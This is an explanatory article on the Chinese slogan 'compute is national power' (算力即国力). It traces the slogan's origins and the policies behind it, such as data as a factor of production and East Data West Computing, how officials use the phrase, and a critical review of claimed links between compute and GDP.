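# "Compute is national power" (算力即国力): a Chinese slogan, its sources and its use abroad

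## What does the slogan mean, and what policies stand behind it?

算力即国力 (*suànlì jí guólì*), "compute is national power", is a Chinese slogan that equates a country's computing capacity with its strength as a state. Compute, or computing power, is the capacity to process data, which in practice means the chips, servers and data centres a country can put to work. Two policies form the slogan's background. Under the first, the Communist Party and the government treat data as a factor of production, an input to the economy alongside land, labour and capital. The second is East Data West Computing (东数西算), a national project that directs demand for computing from China's crowded east to data centres in the west. The slogan itself is not a policy, and the government's main plans for compute, from 2021 and 2023, set sites and targets for data centres without using the phrase.

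### The five characters

算 means "to calculate" and 力 means "power", "force" or "capacity", so 算力 is literally "calculating power". 即 is a terse, slightly bookish word for "is" or "amounts to". 国力 joins 国, "country", to the same 力. The phrase is catchy mostly because the words on either side of 即 both end in 力.

The character 力 also changes meaning within the slogan. In Chinese technical writing it often just means "capacity". The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), by six government bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), uses several such words, including 运载力 for what a network can carry and 存力 for what a data centre can store. The six bodies translated these as "network power" and "storage power", but the translator for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown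 University, preferred "carrying capacity" and "storage capacity". By the same reasoning, 算力 is calculating capacity, which an engineer can measure, whereas the 力 in 国力 means the strength of a state, which has no agreed unit.

国力 has a fuller form in Chinese policy writing, 综合国力 ("comprehensive national power"), which combines a state's economy, armed forces, science and technology, resources and influence abroad. Compute is at most one part of this, so the slogan, read literally, equates a part with the whole. Read more charitably, it means that the other parts now depend on compute, which is debatable.

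English versions of the slogan vary because both nouns have two common translations. 算力 becomes "compute" or "computing power", and 国力 becomes "national power" or "national strength". "Compute is national power" and "computing power is national strength" therefore translate the same five characters. Chinese political terms often have several English translations. For example, a translator's note to the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's think tank, lists four for 网络强国, from "cyber powerhouse" to "network superpower".

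### What the unit counts

In the 2023 plan's glossary, MIIT and its partners define compute as a data-centre server's ability to process data and output the result. The unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), roughly the number of sums with decimals that a machine does in a second. National totals come in EFLOPS, or exaFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, about what two million ordinary laptops can do between them. The total is a plain sum:

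Compute = general-purpose compute + intelligent compute + supercomputing

"Intelligent compute" (智能算力) is the official category for capacity suited to AI, which comes largely from graphics processors and other accelerator chips.

The national total depends on how compute is measured and categorised. A typical AI chip does more operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) than on more precise 32-bit numbers (FP32), so the same hardware yields different totals. CAICT converted its figures to FP32. China Electronics News' *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026) reproduces a press conference in which an MIIT vice-minister gave China's intelligent compute in FP16. CAICT put intelligent compute at 41% of the national total for 2020, while the 2023 plan gives 25% for 2023. The way it is counted must have changed, since China did not scrap its AI chips between those years.

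Official texts also use compute in a broader sense that is closer to the slogan. The 2023 plan opens by calling compute a "new productive force" (新型生产力), another word that ends in 力. The vocabulary is Marxist: productive forces are what a society produces with, and relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and authority under which people work. In one paper, CAICT applied this scheme to the digital economy, with data as the means of production, compute as the productive force and algorithms as the relations of production. Algorithms fit the last category poorly, since they are not relations between people. The pairing of data with compute has lasted better, and it appears in both of the policies behind the slogan. In the same paper, CAICT called compute a reflection of "countries' core competitiveness", an idea close to national power.

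### Data as a factor of production

*How China's plan to reform the factor market will work* (Kajitani, 2022) defines factors of production as all the resources that businesses use to produce goods or services. In textbook economics, each factor earns a return, such as rent for land, wages for labour, and interest or profit for capital. Adding data to the list therefore implies that data can have an owner and a price, and that whoever supplies them has a claim on part of the income.

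Data do not fit this category well. Unlike land, a dataset can be used by any number of firms at once, and a seller who hands over a copy still has the original. A buyer often cannot judge what the data are worth before seeing them, and after seeing them has less reason to pay. Ordinary property law does not settle these issues, so the designation committed the Chinese state to writing new rules.

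The Party designated data a factor of production in 2019, at the fourth plenary session of the 19th Central Committee, according to Xu's *Ecosystem Construction is Key to Data Assets' Inclusion in Financial Statements*. In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued joint guidelines on allocating factors through markets, and named five: land, labour, capital, technology and data. The guidelines were meant to address a broader problem with how China used its inputs. According to *Market-based Reform of Production Factors in China* (2022), China had opened its markets for goods and services much further than its markets for inputs, and used those inputs inefficiently as a result. The guidelines applied market reform to technology and data as well as to the older factors.

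The detailed rules began with the *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2022) on a basic system for data. The text is dated 2 December 2022, and the state news agency Xinhua released it on 19 December. It provides for four systems, which China Daily's *Moves on data set to drive digital fields* (2022) lists as property rights, circulation and trading, distribution of revenue, and security governance. These address fairly directly the difficulties just described of who owns data, how it changes hands, who gets paid, and what must stay protected.

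In 2023 the government created the National Data Administration under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main economic planning body. The new agency's work soon covered compute as well as data. It and the NDRC jointly issued a document on deepening East Data West Computing at the end of 2023, and a year later it co-wrote the NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025). Its head, Liu Liehong, called computing power "the core productive force for a country", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*.

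The two subjects are joined because data needs compute to become valuable. A hospital's archive of scans, for example, earns nothing until somebody trains a diagnostic system on it or searches it for a pattern, and both tasks take compute. *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a study of the "compute economy" by the think tank CAICT, describes compute as an engine that releases the value of data.

Dong, Dong and Ma (2026) provide some evidence that the link works in practice. In *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, they compared listed Chinese firms from 2014 to 2023 and found that East Data West Computing increased firms' use of data. They measured data use partly by applying language models to the management discussion in annual reports, so the result may reflect some talk about data as well as actual use.

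### How East Data West Computing works

The name follows the pattern of older Chinese projects that move a resource across the country. A 2022 report on the website of China's State Council places it after the South-to-North Water Diversion, the west-to-east gas pipeline and the west-east power transmission programme. In this project, data go west over fibre, servers there process or store them, and results come back, so the electricity that runs the servers does not have to be sent east.

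Demand for computing is concentrated in the eastern provinces, where land and energy are scarce. The west has land, as well as wind and sun for generating power. Its cold air also helps cool servers, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. One very large data centre can use almost 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. Zhongwei, a desert-edge city in the north-western region of Ningxia, has an average temperature of 8.8°C, according to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022).

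Planners feared that this demand would conflict with China's climate targets. *Oceans of data lift all boats*, an analysis from MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, cites an environment ministry projection that data centres' share of national energy consumption would rise from about 1.5% in 2020 to 4% by 2025. That projection now looks far too high. Computing centres accounted for 1.6% of electricity use in 2025, according to National Energy Administration data reported in *全球竞逐AI 中国的解法是什么？* (Zhang, 2026), a piece from the state broadcaster CCTV. The two figures may not cover the same facilities, but the definitions would have to differ greatly to explain the gap.

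Accounts that date the project to 2022 give the launch and leave out the planning:

- **December 2020.** The NDRC and three other central departments issued guidelines for a national integrated system of big data centres, which Ouyang (2020), in *Norms to spur big data collaborations*, reported at the time.
- **May 2021.** The government adopted a plan for computing hubs on 24 May and published it two days later, by the dates in Liu (2021). The Chinese text, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, already calls for faster work on the "东数西算" project.
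- **Late 2021.** Beijing designated the first four hubs, all in the west, according to Sixth Tone.
- **February 2022.** The NDRC, the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT and the National Energy Administration approved the remaining hubs and a list of ten data-centre clusters. China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022) announced the project's full launch.

A hub is a region with an assigned role, and a cluster is a concentration of large data centres inside it. The supply hubs are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which are rich in renewable energy. The demand hubs are the capital region (Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei), the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the southern coastal area (Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao), and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* counts three eastern hubs and five western ones, while Xinhua counts four of each.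 They differ only on Chengdu-Chongqing, which is in the south-west but has the population and demand of an eastern hub.

Planners sort computing tasks by how much delay they can tolerate, and the hub plan sets two limits on one-way network delay. Data centres inside cities should stay within about 10 milliseconds, for work such as high-frequency trading and connected vehicles. The large clusters should stay within about 20 milliseconds, for work such as telemedicine, securities business and AI inference (using a trained model to answer queries). Background processing, offline analysis and backup have no limit, and the western hubs take on this work first.

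If a brokerage in Shanghai rented servers in Zhongwei, about 2,000 kilometres away by road, data would take at least 10 milliseconds to travel each way, because light in glass fibre covers some 200 kilometres per millisecond. Detours and switching add to this in real networks. In the 2023 plan, MIIT and its partners aimed to hold delay between hub clusters to 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, which here gives 15 milliseconds. That is too slow for high-frequency trading, which stays in Shanghai. Training a model on last year's trades or archiving the records can move west with no loss, because a fraction of a second doesn't matter in a job that takes several days. In *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026), Zhang Xianghong, who leads a standards group on data infrastructure, makes the same distinction between remote surgery, which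 needs priority, and large-model training and film rendering, which can wait.

With a latency of 15 milliseconds, AI inference would meet the 20-millisecond limit even when run from Ningxia. Which work can be done in the west therefore depends partly on network quality, and changes as the links improve. It also depends on cost. The hub plan calls for more bandwidth and lower charges for long-distance transmission, without which a cheap western server can still be expensive to use.

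### The policy since 2023

The 2023 action plan set numerical targets for the design. MIIT and its partners planned to raise computing power from 220 EFLOPS in 2023 to 300 in 2025, the share of intelligent compute from 25% to 35%, and the number of intelligent computing centres from 30 to 50. They also gave the west a larger role. In 2021 the western hubs were meant for storage and jobs that could tolerate delays. By 2023 the ministries also wanted AI computing centres there, a natural extension because model training can tolerate delays too.

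Attention then moved from building data centres to connecting them. At the end of 2023, the NDRC and the National Data Administration issued a document on a "national integrated compute network". The data administration explained it soon afterwards in an interview, reposted by the Ewenki Autonomous Banner government, a county-level authority in Inner Mongolia, as *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024). The agency describes a scheduling system that would let users draw on general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing capacity across regions and industries, much as a grid operator dispatches power stations. This is difficult because different owners run the machines on different kinds of chip. Wang and Wu report that a standards committee had issued nine technical documents by June 2026 to make such machines work under one scheme.

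According to Wang and Wu's summary, the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for further work on East Data West Computing, the integrated national network and a computing infrastructure with several tiers. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, said China should step up planning and construction of six networks: compute, water, a new type of power grid, next-generation communications, underground urban pipes and logistics. The State Council then made arrangements to carry this out.

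That list treats compute as infrastructure, alongside drains and freight depots. Zhang similarly calls compute the "water, electricity and coal" (水电煤) of the AI age, using an everyday Chinese expression for household utilities. Calling compute a utility means that a country cannot do without it, which is a more modest claim than calling it national power. People also expect utilities to be cheap and available everywhere, and in July 2026 compute did not yet meet that standard. Zhang lists tight supply, high prices and a continuing mismatch between regions, which East Data West Computing was meant to solve.

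## Where does the phrase come from, and who in China uses it?

The earliest use of 算力即国力 found so far comes from Taiwan, in or around August 2023, and concerns Taiwan's own strength. On the mainland, the nearest match is a September 2026 commentary from Chongqing headlined "Compute is also national power". No central document has turned up with either wording, based on web and news searches for 算力即国力 and for 算力就是国力, the same slogan with the everyday word for "is". Such searches match exact Chinese phrases poorly and cannot replace reading every plan in full. The phrase is also short enough for several people to have coined it independently, so earlier mainland uses probably exist.

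### A Taiwanese supercomputer

The Taiwanese source is a radio interview with Wu Han-chang (吳漢章), general manager of 台智雲 (Taiwan AI Cloud), which rents out supercomputing for AI. *前瞻計畫4年50億催生全球前20大超級電腦「台灣杉二號」,建構台版ChatGPT*, by 吳 and 張, is a write-up of the interview with the slogan in its headline, after Wu's name and a colon. In the article itself, the slogan appears only in a subheading, in quotation marks, and never in a sentence quoted from Wu. It is also in quotation marks in the introduction on the programme's transcript page. The words may be Wu's or an editor's, and the quotation marks could mean that the saying was already in use. The date is approximate because it comes from a notice on the transcript page for a programme on 27 August 2023.

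Wu supports the idea with the example of Taiwania 2, a supercomputer that ranked about 20th in the world. Taiwan's government committed NT$5 billion over four years to it in 2018, before most people understood why AI would need so much compute. Wu's company later used it to build a language model with 176 billion parameters. He argued that without the machine Taiwan could only have been a "user" of generative AI, and that several south-east Asian countries were interested in Taiwan's compute because they had data but no compute of their own. National power here means being able to build models at home and having compute that neighbouring countries want, which is a much narrower idea than comprehensive national power and easier to defend.

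Wu was also describing a product his company sells. The computer maker ASUS set up the company in 2021, and in a press release carried by UNIKO's Hardware (2023), ASUS's chairman called it Asia's only provider of commercial AI supercomputing.

Similar language appeared elsewhere that year. DIGITIMES Asia's *AI Expo Taiwan 2023, hosted by DIGITIMES, showcases Taiwan's AI prowess* opens with Sun Tzu's line that more calculations win and fewer lose, and applies it to the way computing power "underpins national competitiveness". This is a pun, since Sun Tzu's 算 are the calculations a general makes before a battle. On the mainland, the equipment maker H3C and the think tank CAICT wrote in their *2023 智能算力发展白皮书*, a white paper dated August 2023, that "intelligent compute is innovation power" (智能算力就是创新力). With 国力 in place of 创新力, that would almost be the slogan. The pattern is so easy to adapt that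 the slogan may have no single author.

### Older pride in supercomputers

Chinese writers linked computing to national standing before the AI boom, usually by pointing to a single machine. China's Tianhe-1A topped the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers, in 2010. Some weeks before the release of ChatGPT, 卢 and 窦 (2022) recalled in the Hunan Daily that the Tianhe series had repeatedly ranked first. They took this as a sign that China's home-grown computing had reached an advanced international level, and wanted Hunan, where the machines were developed, to use its compute to support self-reliance in science and technology.

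The theme returned in June 2026, when the Chinese supercomputer 灵晟 (Lingsheng) took first place with 2.198 EFLOPS. The Economic Daily covered the result in *中国超算再登顶意味什么* ("What Does Chinese Supercomputing's Return to the Top Mean?", 2026).

A supercomputer record shows that a country can design and build one extremely difficult machine. The slogan usually refers to how much computing is available to everyone in the country, and a country could hold the record and still be short of AI chips. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent compute in June 2026. That is about a thousand times Lingsheng's figure, but the two are not comparable because the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic and the national total uses 16-bit.

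### "Compute is also national power"

The Chongqing commentary, *算力也是国力*, appeared on 17 September 2026 on Shangyou News, a local news site. Shangyou credits it to 重庆瞭望 (Chongqing Liaowang, roughly "Chongqing Outlook") but does not name an author or identify who runs that outlet. It is therefore a local media text, and its wording cannot be attributed to the central government.

The "also" (也) makes compute one component of national power, which fits the idea of comprehensive national power better than equating the two with 即. The word 国力 occurs only in the headline. In the body, the writer calls compute a new "key productive force" after heat and electricity, and "an important measure of national competitiveness" (国家竞争力的重要衡量标准). Calling compute a measure of competitiveness, as steel output once was, is a weaker claim than calling it national power.

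Most of the argument is about regional economics. The writer says that computing is cheaper in the west, so start-ups can afford to run models, and that firms with plenty of compute can try out more designs and improve their products faster. The writer adds that combining eastern capital, technology and talent with western energy and space can benefit both regions.

The main example is the carmaker Changan, which used computing capacity in Xinjiang to train a driving model. According to the commentary, training time fell from 30 days to 24 hours, and R&D costs fell by more than 30%. A thirtyfold speed-up probably comes mostly from using many more chips at once, wherever they are, so it is weak evidence of any advantage to computing in western China. The cost saving is better evidence of the benefit of cheap power there, though the writer does not break it down.

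The second part of the argument is about a national market, whose common rules would let data centres share spare capacity across regions. By the end of 2025 China had built 145 trunk fibre cables around the computing hubs, and a monitoring platform now connects all 31 provincial-level regions.

The writer then credits the state with building ahead of demand. Chinese use of large models rose from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026 (a token is a small chunk of text that a model processes), which is a good argument for having started early. But the commentary also gives a rack occupancy of 71.4% for China's computing facilities, so more than a quarter of the rack space was empty.

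The commentary never mentions the United States, export controls or the armed forces. The "unique competitive advantage" it describes is China's ability to match energy in its west with demand in its east. The commentary is probably less belligerent than readers would expect from the headline alone.

### What Xi and his officials call compute

More senior speakers generally use more cautious wording. On 16 October 2026 Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia where Huawei, Alibaba and Apple have data centres. Xinhua's *读懂算力* (2026) reports him as saying that the compute network was one of the "six networks" the state was planning and building, and that the compute industry was in a phase of accelerating growth and had broad prospects. In these reported remarks, he described compute as infrastructure and a promising industry, but did not equate it with national power.

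The grander language in that article comes from Xinhua's reporter, Zhou Yuan. Zhou compares compute with irrigation in the agricultural age and electricity in the industrial age, and calls it the "core base" (核心底座) of the digital economy and of "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth led by technology. A careless reader could easily credit Xi with these phrases because his remarks open the article. Zhou also reports an official target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent compute by 2030, about four and a half times the level of June 2026.

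Xi had used similarly plain language at a Politburo study session, where he called for coordinated construction of compute infrastructure and for more development and sharing of data. The Guangming Daily's *数字中国建设需要强大算力支撑* (2026), a theory article on why a "digital China" needs strong compute, quotes this remark. It also quotes the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which has a chapter on the "efficient supply" of compute, algorithms and data. The outline calls for computing resources that are large-scale, intensively used, green and widely affordable, which are terms planners use for a utility.

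Ministries go a little further. The planning commission's website, as quoted by OpenGov Asia, describes compute as "an important part of the infrastructure for national economic development". MIIT and its partners called it a "new productive force" in their 2023 plan.

Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, came closest to the slogan when he called computing power "the core productive force for a country" in an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*. According to the South China Morning Post's English account, he argued that new materials, biopharmaceuticals, gene technology and the exploration of the deep sea, air and space had created unprecedented demand for computing infrastructure. He said a unified national system would lower costs and help China make breakthroughs in fields such as quantum information, but accepted that concentrating resources would create security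 problems.

Liu's phrase is still weaker than the slogan. His claim was about the source of a country's output, and it leads to a claim about national power only if output determines a state's strength. Many Party theorists would readily accept that premise, but Liu's phrase does not include it.

### Growth, competition and the fear of dependence

State media repeat a small stock of phrases about compute. China Daily's *Country striving to build up computing muscle* (2023) had made Zhou's comparison with irrigation and electricity three and a half years earlier, in the same Chinese words. China Daily also called compute both an important foundation of the economy and a new focus of technological competition, as 卢 and 窦 had in almost the same words in 2022. The repetition is good evidence that these are standard phrases, but weak evidence that the writers reached the same conclusion independently.

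Comparing compute to irrigation and electricity presents it as a means of development, since both made other kinds of work possible and one region could have them without another going without. The comparison is common in Taiwan too. President Lai Ching-te spoke of making compute like water and electricity when he opened a computing centre in Tainan in December 2025, according to the financial news site Anue. The People's Daily Overseas Edition is similarly upbeat in *中国“算” 就是行* (roughly, "Chinese computing really delivers"), a 2026 round-up of foreign coverage. It opens with desert wind powering data centres, seawater cooling them and satellites carrying computing stations in orbit.

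Other writers present compute as a contest. In June 2026 *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua publishes for the Party's propaganda department, ran *算力竞争：另一场“能源”争夺战* ("Compute competition: another battle for 'energy'"). Its summary calls compute "a new focus of global competition". This is closer to the slogan, since the word "power" invites comparison with other states, but compute is still only one of the fields in which states compete.

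The Guangming Daily article makes the clearest defensive argument. It calls for China to build a computing system under its own control, both to protect "digital sovereignty" and to keep the initiative in its future development. It warns of 卡脖子 ("being gripped by the throat"), the usual Chinese expression for depending on a foreign supplier who can cut off a key technology. Chinese chips still need better performance and manufacturing, and advanced AI chips are hard to obtain. The article proposes a national effort on chip design, packaging and high-speed connections, along with better software for domestic chips. It also recommends keeping Chinese systems reasonably compatible with foreign technology, and running training and inference on separate systems, until China is self-sufficient.

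This argument fits poorly with a literal reading of the slogan. The writer says China ranks second in the world in total compute and has too much low-end capacity, including surplus general-purpose compute in western China. If all compute were national power, that surplus would count as strength, but the writer treats it as waste and wants the state to restrain further construction of this kind. The writer is worried about the shortage of advanced chips, which a single national total doesn't show.

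### Think tanks and companies that sell servers

Think tanks mostly write about competitiveness. CAICT wrote of "core competitiveness" in 2021, and in 2025 it called the compute economy a "strategic fulcrum" (战略支点) for reshaping national competitive advantage. *我国算力服务体系构建及路径研究* (2023), by Chen Xiaohong and colleagues, describes computing services as a key factor in raising a country's digital capability and core competitiveness. These texts all present compute as contributing to national strength, without ruling out other causes.

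Companies have a more direct interest in the subject. IEIT Systems, the server maker long known as Inspur, publishes an index that scores 15 countries on their computing. The company's *2021-2022 全球计算力指数评估报告* (2023) calls compute the "key productive force" (关键生产力) of the digital economy. The next edition, *2022-2023 全球计算力指数评估报告* (2023), uses a stronger term, "core productive force" (核心生产力), which the Hunan Daily's editors had already used in October 2022.

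The index ranks countries by their computing and groups them into "front-runners", "chasers" and "starters". In the later edition, the United States rose from 77 points to 82 in 2022, while China rose from 70 to 71, a small gain that the company blamed on the pandemic. The index supports the ranking with estimates of how much compute adds to growth, and ends by recommending that governments invest more in computing infrastructure. The company stands to gain from such investment, which would include many servers. This commercial motive does not make the company wrong, but its phrases are poor evidence of what the Chinese government thinks.

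Company language is not always separable from state language, however. The sentence about intelligent compute and "innovation power" comes from a joint white paper by H3C, which sells servers and networking equipment, and CAICT, which works under the ministry that plans China's computing infrastructure.

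## Does more computing capacity make a country stronger?

More computing capacity probably makes a country somewhat richer, but the figures that circulate in China do not show by how much. The slogan is about national power, which has no unit of measurement, so researchers have looked at GDP instead. GDP misses much of what armed forces, diplomats and scientists gain from computing.

### The growth estimates

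The most elaborate estimate comes from the computing index that IEIT Systems produces with the market research firm IDC. In the 2021–22 edition, a one-point increase in the index was associated with a 0.35% larger digital economy and a 0.18% larger GDP. A year later, IEIT Systems revised these figures to 0.36% and 0.17%. By either estimate, the five points the United States gained in 2022 would correspond to a little under 1% of its GDP.

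The index scores each country out of 100 on 20 indicators, including server spending, supercomputer rankings, robots and blockchain. IDC's analysts then fitted a straight line relating yearly growth in the index to yearly growth in GDP for 15 countries, nine rich and six developing.

The fitted line shows only that the index and GDP move together. Growing economies have more money for servers, so GDP may be driving the index. Good universities or large internet companies could also raise both. The analysts argued that computing drives GDP because the model fitted better when the index predicted GDP than the other way round. But with two variables and a straight line, the usual measure of fit (R²) is identical in both directions, so it cannot show which one affects the other.

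The data have problems too. Many of the indicators are spending divided by GDP, which puts GDP on both sides of the equation and can create a link that has nothing to do with computing. GDP is also measured in current US dollars, so exchange rates affect it. IEIT Systems reports that French GDP shrank by 5.9% in 2022. The French economy grew that year, but the euro fell against the dollar.

The company backs up its regression with a theoretical model, in which a firm's output is:

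Y = A × (H̄K)^α × H^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, K the firm's ordinary capital, H its computing capital, H̄ the average computing capital across the economy, and α a number between 0 and 1. The formula includes H̄ because the model assumes spillovers, meaning that each firm's computing makes every firm's ordinary capital more productive. If all firms are alike, H̄ equals H and the formula reduces to Y = A × K^α × H. Doubling compute then doubles output, however much compute the country already has. The company's conclusion that compute can sustain long-run growth follows directly from this very strong assumption. Even in this model, shifting investment towards compute speeds up growth only if compute earns a higher return than other capital, so a government would want to compare those returns before investing.

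IEIT Systems also claims that each dollar of IT spending "drives" 29 dollars of GDP and 15 dollars of digital economy. These figures appear to be simply GDP and the digital economy divided by IT spending. If IT spending is about 3.4% of GDP, the first ratio is 29, and since the digital economy was about half of GDP in the sample, the second is roughly 15. This method makes any kind of spending appear more powerful when a country spends less on it.

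A claim by Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering may have the same flaw. According to Ma (2025), in *China charging ahead in computing power*, Wu said that every yuan invested in computing power drives 3 to 4 yuan of GDP growth. Ma does not say how the figure was calculated, what period it covers or what counts as investment, so readers cannot check it.

### One per cent more compute

A Guangming Daily article on a "digital China" said, without naming a source, that 1% more compute raises GDP by 0.426 per thousand (0.0426%) on average. CAICT had published the same figure a year earlier, using data on 336 Chinese cities from 2017 to 2022. Its researchers related the logarithm of each city's GDP to the logarithm of its compute, controlling for population, public finances, investment, retail sales, farm output, industrial revenue and trade. The coefficient on compute was 0.0426, meaning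 that 1% more compute was associated with 0.0426% more GDP.

If the elasticity is constant, larger changes follow from a simple formula:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (new compute ÷ old compute)^0.0426

With 30% more compute, the formula gives 1.30^0.0426, about 1.011, or 1.1% more GDP. China's intelligent compute grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, which gives 2.77^0.0426, about 1.044. That is 4.4% more GDP, which would be most of a normal year's growth in China.

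A 4.4% gain in GDP doesn't follow from CAICT's estimate, which measures the effect of total compute, including ordinary servers. Intelligent compute made up only about a third of the total at the end of 2024. If that third grew by 177% and the rest stayed the same, total compute would rise by 57% and the implied gain in GDP would be 1.9%. The data also end in 2022, before the boom in generative AI, and the elasticity may not stay constant when compute nearly triples.

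CAICT's appendix gives another reason for caution. When the researchers split the cities by GDP, the coefficient was 0.0286 for richer cities and −0.3609 for poorer ones. Taken literally, the second number means that a poor city would lose 22% of its GDP by doubling its compute, which is not believable. CAICT argues that a young computing industry consumes money and labour before it produces much. That could explain a small negative effect but hardly one this large, so a fragile model is the more likely reason.

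The researchers also tested whether compute raised GDP more in cities with national data-centre clusters. They found a significant extra effect in 2021, at the lenient 10% level, but not in 2020 or 2022. The main text still describes the policy's boost to growth as long-lasting.

### A natural experiment on listed firms

Dong, Dong and Ma came closer to testing for cause by treating East Data West Computing as a natural experiment. Individual firms did not choose the hub regions, although the government's choice was not random, so the researchers could compare firms in those regions with firms elsewhere, before and after 2021. They attributed any extra change among firms in the hub regions to the policy, a method called difference-in-differences. The sample has 24,146 yearly observations of listed firms, excluding banks, property developers and companies that sell computing.

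From 2021, data-use scores rose by 0.0101 more for firms in hub regions than for other firms. This difference is 12.9% of the average score (standard error 0.0040; 95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 23% of the average). The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. The result also held when the researchers replaced their text-based score with a count of digital patents, which a company cannot inflate by using popular terms in its annual report.

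This is the best evidence cited here, but it concerns how much firms use data, not how productive they are. The study also found a positive effect on GDP per head in hub cities, but the effect was significant only at the 10% level and the study does not report its size.

The choice of regions also makes the policy's effect hard to measure. The hubs include Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where much of China's technology industry is based, so anything else that favoured such places after 2021 could look like an effect of the policy. On the other hand, firms outside the hubs can rent servers in hubs such as Ningxia, which would make the measured effect too small.

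The effect was stronger for large firms and in the eastern hubs, and it was statistically significant only for firms that were already good at handling data. Compute seems to help most where skills and customers already exist.

### What the national totals leave out

All these estimates need a figure for compute, and that figure depends on how officials count. Ma reports the industry ministry's total for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, of which 90 was intelligent compute. CAICT put intelligent compute alone at 748 EFLOPS in March 2025. The eightfold difference is too large to come from chips installed in those three months. The 748 is in FP16, while the 90 is probably in FP32, like CAICT's earlier totals. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 19.5 trillion in standard FP32, so the choice of number format alone can change the result sixteenfold.

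Anyone who compared the 280 EFLOPS of late 2024 with the latest figure, 2,185, would conclude that Chinese compute had grown almost eightfold in 18 months. The FP16 figures give a better idea of the pace:

- **June 2025:** 788 EFLOPS, from a vice-minister's speech in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025).
- **December 2025:** 1,590 EFLOPS, from a National Data Administration report covered in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).
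- **March 2026:** 1,882 EFLOPS, in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).
- **June 2026:** 2,185 EFLOPS, in 周 and 唐 (2026), *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*.

Not every announcement states the numerical precision, but the numbers fit a single series. They imply that capacity doubled in the second half of 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an IDC forecast of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of that year. The official figure was about 50% higher. Better counting may explain part of this. CAICT says that government statistics had long failed to keep up with new capacity, and the ministry has since built an automated monitoring system.

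A total in EFLOPS also measures only speed, but training a large model depends on memory and connections too, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) says that training a large base model takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, whereas much smaller centres can fine-tune models or answer queries. 古 and 杨's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026. If the same chips were spread across hundreds of small centres, the national total would be identical, but China would struggle to train a leading model.

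A country's installed capacity may not all be in use. 周 and 唐 report a rack occupancy of 71.4%, which is the share of racks with equipment in them. Multiplying 2,185 EFLOPS by 71.4% would not give the compute in use, because empty racks contain no chips and should not be in the total. Occupancy also doesn't show whether the installed machines are busy. CAICT found that the workload of AI computing centres varied widely, and singled out centres built by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to deliver more value.

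Western China has a surplus of general-purpose compute, according to the Guangming Daily article, but it is short of the "intelligent" compute that AI needs. In June 2026 the west had 32.6% of China's intelligent compute and the east had 55.9%, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026).

### China's share and America's

China ranks second in the world in intelligent compute, but it is far behind the United States. Tao cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute in 2025 and China about 15%, a ratio of nearly five to one. The US think tank RAND put the American advantage in high-performance clusters at up to ten to one.

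IEIT Systems' index shows a much smaller gap, with China only 11 points behind the United States in 2022. The index is older, and it also counts smartphones, cloud adoption and efficient cooling, where the two countries are closer. But some of the gap in AI chips may be recent. IEIT Systems reported that China overtook the United States in spending on AI servers in 2021, the year before Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China.

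China's official total for computing capacity has nearly tripled since June 2025, so its share of the world's capacity may have grown. If China had 15% then and other countries had added no capacity since, it would now have about a third. Other countries have also added capacity, so the true share must be lower, though it could still be above 15%.

### Is compute the bottleneck?

The argument for capacity is strongest when demand exceeds supply, as it did in 2026, because a country with more compute can then use more AI. In *Computing power a strategic resource in AI era* (2026), Shen, chief economist of the online retailer JD.com, describes a severe worldwide shortage. AI agents now carry out whole jobs instead of answering single questions, and models "think" at length before they respond. Researching an industry and writing a report on it can keep a model running for hours and consume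 millions of tokens. Shen says that many providers now reserve their compute for the services that earn money directly.

Capacity also acts as a threshold. A country without a single large cluster cannot train its own leading model, however clever its engineers are.

But the amount of useful work also depends on how well people use the machines. A data centre that raises the share of time its chips are working from 40% to 60% gains as much as one that buys 50% more chips. Shen says Chinese companies are trying to get more output from each unit of compute, which makes sense for firms that cannot buy all the chips they want. Capacity still matters because people tend to use more AI when it becomes cheaper, and a rival with more chips can adopt the same techniques.

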